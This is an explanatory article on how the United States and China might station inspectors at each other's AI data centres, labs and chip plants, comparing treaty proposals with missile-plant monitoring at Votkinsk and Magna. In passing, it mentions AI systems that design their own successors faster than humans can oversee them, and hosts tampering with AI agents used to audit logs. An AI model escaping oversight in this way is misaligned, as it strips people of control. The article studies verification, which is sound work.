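# Reciprocal resident monitoring of AI facilities: when treaty parties should host each other's monitors, and how it would work

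## What resident monitoring is, and who has proposed it for AI

In reciprocal resident monitoring, states check each other's compliance with an agreement about artificial intelligence (AI) by stationing people, for months or years at a time, at the places where the other's companies and government build and run AI. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar at missile plants after a 1987 treaty. No states do this for AI, but since 2025 three groups of researchers and commentators have published proposals under which the United States and China would let each other's inspectors into AI facilities.

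Under reciprocal resident monitoring, six Chinese engineers might live near a large data centre in Texas on long postings. They would share an office beside the loading dock and work in shifts so that somebody was always on duty. They would have a list of every rack of AI chips in the building, and whenever a lorry took servers away, one of them would check the serial numbers against the list. Six Americans would have the same kind of office, badges and access rules at a data centre of about the same size in Inner Mongolia. Both sides would know that if Chinese guards started keeping the Americans away from the loading dock, Washington could do the same to the Chinese engineers in Texas.

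The scene is an illustration, including the number six, but it helps define the terms. The engineers are resident monitors, people whom one state stations continuously at or beside a facility in another to check compliance with an agreement. In Texas, the United States is the host and China is the sending state, and in Inner Mongolia the roles are swapped. This is reciprocal hosting because both states host on matching terms. Both data centres are declared facilities, meaning that each government has reported its own site to the other and opened it to monitoring. Monitors can live only at declared sites, so every proposal needs another way to find undeclared ones.

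### Data centres, laboratories and chip plants

An agreement on AI could put monitors in data centres, AI laboratories and chip plants. A data centre is a warehouse of computers with a very large electricity supply, where companies train AI models and run finished ones for customers, which is called inference. A monitor there can count hardware, watch what enters and leaves and, with the right instruments, learn something about what the computers are doing. An AI laboratory, meaning the offices of a company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, houses the researchers who write the training code, choose the experiments and send jobs to data centres that may be a thousand miles away. It may contain hardly any chips, so a monitor there would mostly read logs and ask questions. A chip plant makes or assembles processors or memory for AI, and a monitor there would count the output and record who receives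 it.

The plant's tally gives the number of chips that should exist. If the data centres' inventories account for a different number, somebody should investigate.

This sort of bookkeeping would be hopeless for most software, because anyone can copy a program or carry an idea across a border. Frontier AI, however, also needs thousands of expensive chips that very few companies know how to make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how narrow the supply chain is. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, a figure the United Nations (2025) also gives in a brief on verifying frontier AI. Probably only two or three plants can run the process that most of these chips need.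 Two or three companies dominate the special high-bandwidth memory, and one company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the silicon. An inspector can also tell an AI chip from a phone chip by features such as its large high-bandwidth memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices.

The usual unit for counting computing hardware is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, which lets people add up hardware of different makes. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

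Two problems make the count less useful. The first is China's growing domestic chip supply chain, a complication that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The second develops more slowly but is more serious. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. If that continues, the smallest cluster worth worrying about will shrink at the same rate, and monitors will have to find clusters they could safely ignore when the parties signed. Some of the proposals therefore restrict research as well as hardware.

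### Residents, visitors, sensors and domestic auditors

States already have several ways to monitor each other, and a resident monitor is one of the more intrusive. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into three groups by what each requires from the monitored state. National technical means, such as satellites and intercepted signals, require no permission. Access-dependent methods require the state to let inspectors in, and hardware-dependent methods require an agreement about the chips.

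A satellite can find a data centre and perhaps measure how much heat it gives off, but it can't detect whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. That requires closer access, and the simplest form is a visit by inspectors for a limited time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a basic version in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. States could begin this at once if they agreed to the access. But between visits, inspectors depend on the cameras. A resident monitor is also there on days when no visit is scheduled, and after a few months knows roughly what normal operation looks like, which makes unusual activity much easier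 to notice.

Engineers would like to replace much of this with sensors, including on-chip mechanisms that report a chip's location or use to a distant inspector. Scher and colleagues hope for that too, but they think owners could bypass the monitoring through security holes in current chips, or decline to install the firmware update that adds it. They rely on an estimate that such mechanisms need two to five years of development before they could withstand a capable state trying to cheat undetected. Until then, resident monitors would fill in for these mechanisms and guard whatever sensors exist.

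Domestic auditors are the easiest to confuse with resident monitors, since they may sit in the same building and do much the same work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at each American commercial nuclear power plant. For AI, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed an independent evaluator inside each laboratory with continuing access to training. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao compares this proposal with Chinese rules, which let regulators inspect a provider's training data and algorithms but give no outside evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during development. Either system might catch a reckless company, but neither would do much to reassure a rival government that worries the state and the company are breaking the agreement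 together. In that case the auditor would be working for the side under suspicion, whereas a resident monitor is employed by the rival government.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its leaders have long argued that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. MIRI's technical governance team published the agreement by Scher and colleagues in November 2025, as a full treaty text with commentary. The agreement aims to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

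The central rule bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The cap is deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. The rules also cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP and ban research that would make training much more efficient. To make all this checkable, each state has 120 days to move every sizeable cluster of AI chips (the threshold is 16 H100-equivalents) into declared facilities.

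American and Chinese inspectors turn up at several points in the text:

- Before any run in the monitored band can start, inspectors representing both countries have to be physically present at the facility, and both have to approve it in writing. Either can refuse. They may not take data or storage devices away with them.
- At declared data centres, the parties accept continuous on-site verification of how the chips are used.
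- In selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies, the two governments supply embedded auditors.

A specialist staff, the Coalition Technical Body, also coordinates monitoring of chip production from fabrication to installation at a declared site. It must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, because each runs its own verification effort.

It is unclear how much of this requires resident inspectors. An inspector who signs off a training run has to be there when it starts, but could fly in for it. The Technical Body may use in-person inspectors for "continuous on-site verification", but it may also choose other methods, such as tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared computing jobs. At facilities that bear on national security, the draft allows more instruments and fewer foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues are firmer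 in the commentary, where they write that, given the weakness of current chips, verification would likely require either continuous on-site monitoring or switching the chips off until better technology arrives. The draft therefore seems to need resident inspectors at the big sites for at least the first few years, with fewer as the instruments improve.

The reciprocity also applies only to the United States and China. A monitored training run in France would need American and Chinese inspectors on site and their signatures on the approval, but the current text does not require a French signature for a run in Nevada. Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of who leads in AI, and they leave room for other states to join the Executive Council, the governing body whose only initial members are the United States and China.

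MIRI's previous draft treaty gave the same job to an international agency. *Article VII* of that draft, which is on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists nearly the same methods, from in-person inspectors to reruns of declared work. A new body, the ISIA, does the verification. Its secretariat chooses the methods, and it repeats the declared computations at its own facility. In the November version, the technical staff set standards and collect declarations, while the parties conduct inspections with their own capabilities, including their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues explain that they believe the United States and China would insist on verification based on their own analysis. They point to the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which left verification to the two parties.

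The important difference for reciprocal hosting is whether the inspector works for an agency or for the rival state. An agency's inspector answers to the agency, so a state that distrusts the agency learns little from her reports. A rival state can believe its own inspector, but the host has then let in someone whose government would like to have its secrets.

A standing presence matters more under the November draft than the draft emphasises. A party that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours, but the Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus. The United States and China both sit on the Council, so as written, either could veto an inspection of itself. Challenge inspections between the two states that matter most would therefore require the suspect's consent, and the treaty would have to rely more on the people and instruments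 already in place.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist. They list its drawbacks: lost benefits from AI, the loss of the American lead, and the risk that verification leaks sensitive information. They also outline a staged approach that begins with confidence-building and transparency and only later reaches the full agreement.

### Whole-lab inspection

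On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. A common reply is that the United States can't slow down because it couldn't check that China was slowing down too, at least until engineers perfect monitoring hardware that a determined state can't fool. Eight days after the employees' appeal, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argued against that reply. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had suggested the article's premise, which was to put human inspectors inside the companies instead of relying on such hardware.

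Under whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the other country's frontier AI companies, and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They could work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, question employees and inspect the hardware. AI Frontiers compares their access to that of a company's chief information security officer, but without the power to operate anything. It says most of the necessary monitoring systems already exist, because AI companies log their experiments to track computing costs, and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, so sharing these records with inspectors would largely be a matter of granting permissions.

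MIRI's rule is about quantity, while AI Frontiers considers more specific rules. It treats a restriction on AI systems that do AI research by themselves as the most urgent, since a system that designs its own successor could improve faster than people can oversee it. Inspectors would identify the jobs using the most computing power and check whether they were research into stronger capabilities. They could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, or stop agents from launching training runs. Other rules would cover post-training, the additional training that turns a raw model into a useful product. Inspectors would measure how much more capable the model had become and examine what the training data was teaching it. They could also confirm that a data centre had been converted so that it can run models but not train new ones from scratch.

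Counting chips can't show what a training run is for. Two runs may use the same number of chips for the same number of days, one to make a model safer and the other to make it better at designing AI. The difference shows up in the code, the data and the conversations of the people involved, so if the parties want a rule about the purpose of research, they probably need someone in the laboratory to check it.

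The proposal covers how a host might cheat in less detail. The logs belong to the company under inspection, and AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors might direct the company's own AI agents to search them for violations. The host built those agents and could have tampered with them. AI Frontiers also suggests a trusted outside AI, which is better, though both governments would have to trust it. Inspectors also cannot visit a laboratory that nobody has declared, and governments will be least willing to declare their classified projects. To find undeclared projects, AI Frontiers proposes making the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records, comparing those with the computers at the visible projects, and checking satellite images and electricity use for the rest. That may well work for large sites, but it means that the low-tech proposal depends on the same accounting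 for chips as the others.

The AI Frontiers essay responds to the objection about trade secrets by arguing that rival states can already steal most of them. It ends with the precedent of American and Russian inspectors, who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. The precedent is real, but a government reveals much less by letting foreign inspectors count warheads than by letting them read a company's internal messages.

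### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might run out of control. Its sequel, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, was published in July 2026 and written by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* is a recommendation in the form of a story. In the story, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if left alone, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, summarize the aim as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development instead of a race.

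The central deal has to work even if each side tries as hard as it can to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario who is not one of its listed authors, lays out the steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, sending auditors into the chip factories and allowing sales only to licensed customers. They track down existing chips, using signs that satellites can detect, such as power consumption, to find large data centres and sales records to find the rest. Then they move nearly all of the chips into licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other side's auditors may inspect.

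The audits in Plan A would enforce a limit on AI capability that rises over time. Both countries would raise the limit at the same time and rate until a long pause in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Existing companies would continue to train and sell models from inside the monitored sites.

Plan A's auditors have a narrower job than AI Frontiers' inspectors. Technology in the data centre does most of the monitoring, and the auditors check that it is installed and that nobody has interfered with it. According to Astral Codex Ten, this equipment would take one or two years to get ready. Plan A's supporters have not committed to whether the auditors would live at the whitesites or visit them. One argument for residence is that a device inspected only twice a year could be tampered with between inspections.

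The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The claim that each side could be confident of having at least that share of the other's chips under audit rests on this estimate, and no government has tried such a search. If a country owned, for illustration, the equivalent of 5 million H100s, the remaining 1.5 percent would be equivalent to 75,000 H100s. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use (low-precision calculation and chips running at 50 percent utilization), 16 H100s would need two years to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, while the hidden 75,000 would need less than four hours.

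The AI Futures Project accepts that 1.5 percent of chips may go unmonitored because it is guarding against a different danger. It calculates that a state secretly using those chips would need more than a decade to reach a runaway improvement in AI, and it wants the deal to have achieved its purpose before then. A gap that is tolerable in a ten-year managed race would quickly defeat a cap on training runs. Scher and colleagues make the general point that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. A negotiator therefore has to know which rule the monitors are there to verify before she can say whether 98.5 percent is good enough.

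### Where the United States and China stand in late 2026

The two governments are talking about AI more than they were a year ago. By late November 2026, they had announced no agreement to inspect or monitor each other's AI facilities, whether with resident monitors or by other means.

The talks grew out of President Trump's visit to China in May. After the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. According to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, the US trade representative said at the time that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the AI discussions. This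 excludes the starting point of all three proposals.

During President Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to both ideas. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which nearly match. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round in or by November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. (The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's current name for all artificial intelligence, where the Chinese text uses "AI".) Governments choose what to report through such a channel. The US-China channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, described communication that still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

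Bessent had said that the next talks, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, would work out how the two countries could warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. Sharing testing methods would be a modest step toward verification, since two states that measure a model in the same way can at least discuss the same result. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the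 talks includes this. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026), and of moderate safety regulations, but did not say what either would contain.

These remarks do not amount to the first stage of a monitoring agreement. On the day he met Xi, Trump also told the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. That objection might not cover a bilateral deal with matching inspectors, but it would almost certainly cover an agency like the one in MIRI's earlier draft. The chip supply chain is also splitting along national lines. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers over Chinese objections, and that same week Washington announced a supply-chain security declaration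 with nine partner countries, which did not include China. Both governments would have to reverse course to allow the joint auditors in chip factories that Plan A requires.

Still, officials could raise the subject in the dialogue. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommends that the US government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures and draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. This preparation would not commit either country to hosting the other's monitors. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

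## What earlier treaties did: resident monitors at missile plants and nuclear sites

American and Chinese officials drafting an agreement with resident monitors would have one full precedent. From July 1988 until May 2001, American monitors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, and Soviet (later Russian) monitors lived near a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 people at its post, and they watched the exits around the clock.

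Both posts came from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to make no more. They did most of the checking through visits. The treaty text, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and ten a year for another five, or 185 in total. These visits excluded missile factories, and a country planning to cheat by building new missiles would need a factory, so the residents filled an important gap.

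### A permitted missile that looked like a banned one

Votkinsk was a closed city of about 100,000 people, roughly 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. Its factory had assembled three of the missiles the treaty banned, including the SS-20, which worried the Americans most. If the factory had shut down its missile lines, satellites might have been enough to monitor it. But the Soviet Union told American negotiators that it would keep assembling another missile there, the SS-25, which had intercontinental range and so fell outside the treaty.

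*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online, describes how similar the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were. Their first stages looked alike, as did the railcars that carried them out of the factory, and their canisters were about the same size and weight. Inside the canister, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. The Americans worried that an SS-20 might leave the factory in an SS-25 canister. To rule that out, they needed to count the stages or detect a 20-centimetre difference in length through a closed canister.

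Soviet negotiators in Geneva proposed that American monitors use scales, measuring equipment and an imaging device that would show the missile's length and diameter without damaging it. The two sides also agreed that the Americans could open a few randomly chosen canisters each year, so that a cheat could not predict which missiles they would look at.

The United States in particular insisted on monitoring factory exits, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. It assembled no missile like the SS-25, so none of its own factories posed the same problem. It offered Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna for reciprocity. That plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile, from 1982 to 1987.

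### The trigger in Article XI

The treaty named both sites, but the right to monitor them came from a general rule in paragraph 6 of Article XI. A party could station monitors at the exits of any plant where the other party did the final assembly of ground-launched ballistic missiles that used a stage "outwardly similar" to a stage of one of the solid-fuel missiles the treaty banned.

This trigger had no minimum quantity, so a factory that made two such missiles a year was as open to monitoring as one that made fifty. The rule also covered future plants. If the Soviet Union had started assembling SS-25s elsewhere, it would have had six months to let the Americans set up a permanent monitoring system there.

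The first part of the paragraph alone would have put American monitors at Votkinsk, in the Urals, but no monitors at Magna, Utah. The second part prevented this by requiring a party with no such assembly plant to open the exits of an agreed former factory to monitors. The factory had to have produced the banned types, and Magna qualified.

Once two years had passed, both parties would lose the right to keep monitors at the other's factory if neither did the relevant kind of assembly for 12 consecutive months. The right would return if either party resumed. This rule made a large difference later. What the Americans did at Magna did not affect how long the Soviet monitors could stay there. Both posts stayed open as long as SS-25s were coming out of Votkinsk, and both would have closed if the Soviet Union had stopped producing them.

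This is the closest precedent for a rule about when AI hosting should become mutual. An AI version might require a state to host monitors wherever it trains models above a certain size, and require a state with no such site to offer a comparable one. The difficulty would be telling when such training starts. Assembled missiles are large and leave by rail, and the Soviet Union had openly declared that it would keep assembling them. Satellite images can't show a data centre switching from inference to training, so an activity-based trigger for AI would depend on the host's declaration or on monitors already there.

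### What the monitors could do at the gate

The monitors used portal monitoring, continuously checking what passed through a site's gates without general access to the interior. The treaty's inspection protocol, available from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), required the host to maintain a perimeter around the plant and designate one main exit, with at most one road and one rail line no more than 50 metres apart. Any vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile, or its longest stage, had to leave through that exit. The site could have at most two other exits, with sensors on them. Aircraft could land inside the perimeter only in an emergency and after the host had notified the monitors.

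At the main exit, the procedure depended on what the host declared:

1. Before a large and heavy shipment reached the gate, the host told the monitors whether it contained a missile or stage at least as large and heavy as the banned ones.
2. The monitors could weigh and measure any vehicle on its way out. If it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile, they had to let it go.
3. If the vehicle was big enough but the host had declared no missile, the monitors could look inside. The host then had to show that any large container or covered object was not a banned missile.
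4. If the host had declared a missile, the monitors could weigh and measure the canister and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and measure the stages inside, though the missile had to stay where it was.

The third step put the burden of proof on the host. The Soviet Union had to show monitors that a covered object wasn't an SS-20. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to a sealed server crate, and perhaps to a computing job that the host declined to explain.

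Within three days of the end of each month, the team leader had to submit a written report in English and Russian, listing the number of declared missiles that had left and any measurements. Officials from both sides signed it, and the host could add comments. Each government kept a copy, so both would have the same figures if a dispute arose later.

The monitors could patrol the outside of the fence but could not enter the factory, so they did not see how the Soviet Union built its newest missiles. That must have made the arrangement easier for Moscow to accept. Monitoring the exits worked because a missile is large and can only leave by road or rail. AI chips also have to leave by vehicle, though a much smaller one would do, so portal monitoring would suit a chip plant or a rule that keeps declared chips in a particular data centre. It would be nearly useless for checking what a data centre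 computes, because the main product of a training run is a file, which the host can send out through a fibre-optic cable.

### Building and running the posts

The first American team of 24 people started work at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988, and most of them had arrived that day. They stayed in a city hotel, and Soviet escorts took them by bus to the plant, 15 kilometres away. FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes the Americans patrolling the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, always in pairs, and working in shifts around the clock. The Soviet team reached Utah on the same day but waited until 5 July to begin, out of respect for the American national holiday.

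The Soviet monitors had the busier gate, with some 400 to 500 vehicles entering and leaving the 185-acre Magna plant each week. For more than a year they had no installed equipment, so they used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether cargo exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage. In December 1989 the two governments reduced the length threshold to 3.25 metres. They could correct such details because the treaty had created the Special Verification Commission, a joint body where officials dealt with practical questions from the gates.

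The American post, which had no more than 30 people at one factory, needed much more equipment. The history on the FAS site lists traffic lights, closed-circuit television, computers and infrared devices that measured the outline of passing vehicles. A contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company, supplied 23 staff, including engineers, electronic technicians, Russian linguists, physician assistants and chefs. A small group of military officers led them and dealt with the Soviet officials. Soviet crews built three dormitories and an office building. In January 1989, when it was 38 degrees below zero Fahrenheit, the US Air Force flew in ten cargo planes of furnishings and equipment.

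Under the protocol (also on the FAS site), each government paid for its own resident monitors' meals, lodging, transport and medical care, whereas the host provided these for visiting inspectors. Resident monitors had to be citizens of the state that sent them. Each government could propose up to 200 people, and the other could reject anyone on the list within 20 days without giving a reason. The monitors had much the same immunities as diplomats. They could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site for leisure, but only with the host's permission.

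Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived at Votkinsk in February 1991, described life there in a letter that the official history reprints. Thirty people lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask permission 24 hours ahead to go anywhere, and were often refused. Everyone, including Sanders, took 12-hour shifts watching the gate. She also called it the adventure of all adventures, and wrote about hearing unaccompanied singing in the Orthodox church on Easter morning. In Utah, the Soviet monitors were invited to speak to service clubs and attend sports events, always with American escorts, but the rules barred them from visiting private homes.

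Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how Americans were treating the Soviet monitors in Magna, Utah. Douglas Englund and George Connell, the two colonels who alternated in command of the American post, visited Magna when they were back in the United States to check. In Washington, officials answering Soviet requests repeatedly cited two principles, following the treaty and treating both sides' monitors alike. The Magna plant no longer made motors for the Pershing II, so Moscow probably learned little about American missiles there. But the matching site had practical value beyond courtesy, because it gave Soviet officials a standard to hold the Americans to and, if necessary, somewhere to retaliate.

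### The dispute over the X-ray scanner

The United States did not consider its monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational until it had CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough to scan a railcar. It took nearly two years after the treaty entered into force in June 1988 to get the machine working. According to the FAS history, Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings, the Americans had to ship and test the machine, and Soviet officials then had to approve the machine and its operating procedures. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum of agreement covering the equipment and procedures at both sites.

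In late February 1990, Soviet officials raised concerns about the American monitors' X-ray scanner, including its safety, the joint operating procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised him to use it. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory. Peterson's team measured it, and he asked for a scan, but the Soviet side would not move the car into the scanner. Both sides agreed to park it in a building inside the American compound, where the monitors watched it constantly while the two governments talked.

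The railcar stayed there until the evening of 9 March, when the factory's officials announced that they were taking it away and that more cars would leave unscanned. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked for the canister to be opened, using one of the eight openings allowed each year, and the Soviet side complied. Two more missile cars left the same day after a manual inspection but without a scan, over American objections (FAS has the full sequence). Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze.

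The two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days going through the procedures with the people who ran the site. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the scanner, which was operating by the end of March. Lifflander (2015), writing in *The Moscow Times*, calls the episode a rare low point in the treaty's implementation.

The host could weaken the monitoring without expelling anyone by repeatedly objecting that an instrument was not quite ready, and some of its objections may have been sincere. AI monitors would face the same problem with any device that connects to a company's network, since the host could always raise a security concern that sounded reasonable. The Americans at Votkinsk checked the first missile with a cruder fallback method, and they could hold the railcar in a shed for more than a week while officials argued.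 A computing job could continue during a dispute unless the rules kept the disputed chips switched off, and a large cluster could exceed MIRI's training limit in an afternoon.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026) starts with the monitoring at Votkinsk and then considers where comparisons between arms control and AI fail. One difference is that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An inspector therefore has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present.

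That is a fair objection to comparing AI with chemical weapons, but Votkinsk is a better match. The factory was allowed to make one missile that was hard to tell from a banned one, and a data centre that is allowed to run models but not train them presents roughly the same problem. The problem at Votkinsk was manageable because the negotiators could turn it into a measurement. They knew the length of an SS-20's second stage, and monitors could compare that number with an image without judging Soviet intentions. A limit on the size of training runs would at least give monitors a number to check, whereas a ban on research for a particular purpose would not.

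Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. The measurements that distinguished the two missiles at Votkinsk did not change, yet the two governments spent a year and a half working out the procedures. Negotiators of an AI treaty would need a body like the Special Verification Commission, but much faster.

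The missile plants are good evidence that two hostile governments can tolerate each other's resident monitors. The monitoring continued through the collapse of the Soviet Union, and the posts closed on 31 May 2001 because the treaty's 13-year inspection period had ended. The experience doesn't show that monitors would catch a determined cheat, since nobody knows of an attempt to smuggle an SS-20 out of Votkinsk. The monitoring may have deterred Moscow from trying, or Moscow may never have intended to.

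### START I: counting what the factory was allowed to make

American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under the next treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), but their job changed. The treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, limited long-range nuclear weapons without banning them. Article XI gave each party the right to carry out both inspections and "continuous monitoring activities" (U.S. State Department, *START Treaty*).

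The Americans mainly worried about missiles carried on lorries or trains. They feared that Moscow could build more than it declared, hide the extra ones and bring them out in a crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, START I addressed this with several overlapping rules. It limited each side to 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles and 250 spare mobile missiles. Monitors at the assembly plant counted the missiles as they came out, and each missile's serial number went into a shared database. Inspectors visiting a base could later check the missiles there against the database. The treaty also provided for separate "suspect-site" inspections in case Moscow was assembling missiles somewhere else.

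This arrangement is a better model for AI hardware than the INF Treaty, because serial numbers would let monitors check each chip a plant records against the data centres' inventories. But Votkinsk made at most dozens of missiles a year, while an AI agreement would have to track millions of chips. It would also face a political obstacle that START I didn't, because most advanced AI processors come from TSMC in Taiwan. The Soviet Union could open Votkinsk because it owned the factory, but a reciprocal deal between Washington and Beijing would not by itself get monitors into the most important plants.

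START monitoring began in January 1995, a month after the treaty came into force. *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, explains that monitors could still measure vehicles and look inside large ones, but could no longer take X-ray images. The agency kept a permanent post of up to 30 people at Votkinsk, typically on rotations of three, six or 18 weeks. A former inspector quoted by the Congressional Research Service called the work "very monotonous" and said that months could go by without a missile to inspect.

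START I also had a flaw that became important in 2009. Each side's right to keep monitors depended on what the other side was still producing, and DTRA mentions no substitute site like the one Soviet monitors had in Magna. The United States had monitors at Votkinsk and, for about five months in 1995, at Pavlograd in Ukraine, where the Soviet Union had assembled another missile. Russia was to monitor the Thiokol plant at Promontory, Utah, which did the final assembly of the American Peacekeeper missile. That right ended on 27 April 2001, after the United States had stopped making Peacekeepers and a year had passed since it notified Russia. The INF posts closed five weeks later.

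From then on, Americans lived outside a Russian missile factory but no Russians lived outside an American one, even though both sides were following the rules. The INF Treaty had linked the two posts, and activity at one kept the other open. START I let each right lapse separately, so reciprocity ended when one country's production stopped. An AI agreement could easily repeat this mistake. If China moved its largest training runs to two sites while American companies still used ten, or if one country paused training altogether, a rule written like START's would leave only one government hosting monitors.

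### New START had no resident monitors

New START, the treaty that Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, is not a precedent for resident inspectors, though people sometimes cite it as one. Article XI (NTI, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*) provides for two kinds of inspection and for exhibitions, at which one side shows the other a new or converted weapon, but it contains no right to continuous monitoring. The Congressional Research Service states that the treaty did not permit monitoring at the exits of missile assembly plants.

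What the parties got was a yearly quota of short visits. Each could make up to ten "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight "Type Two" inspections, at places such as storage sites and repair facilities. During a Type One visit, the inspectors could pick a missile and count the warheads on it, while covers hid everything except the number. These were useful inspections, and in some ways more intrusive than those of START I. But the inspectors went home afterwards. By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had made 14 of its 18 visits and Russia 12, according to the tally in *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. The warhead counts that AI Frontiers offers as a precedent for whole-lab inspection were visits too. (Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026, as the reference article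 *New START* records.)

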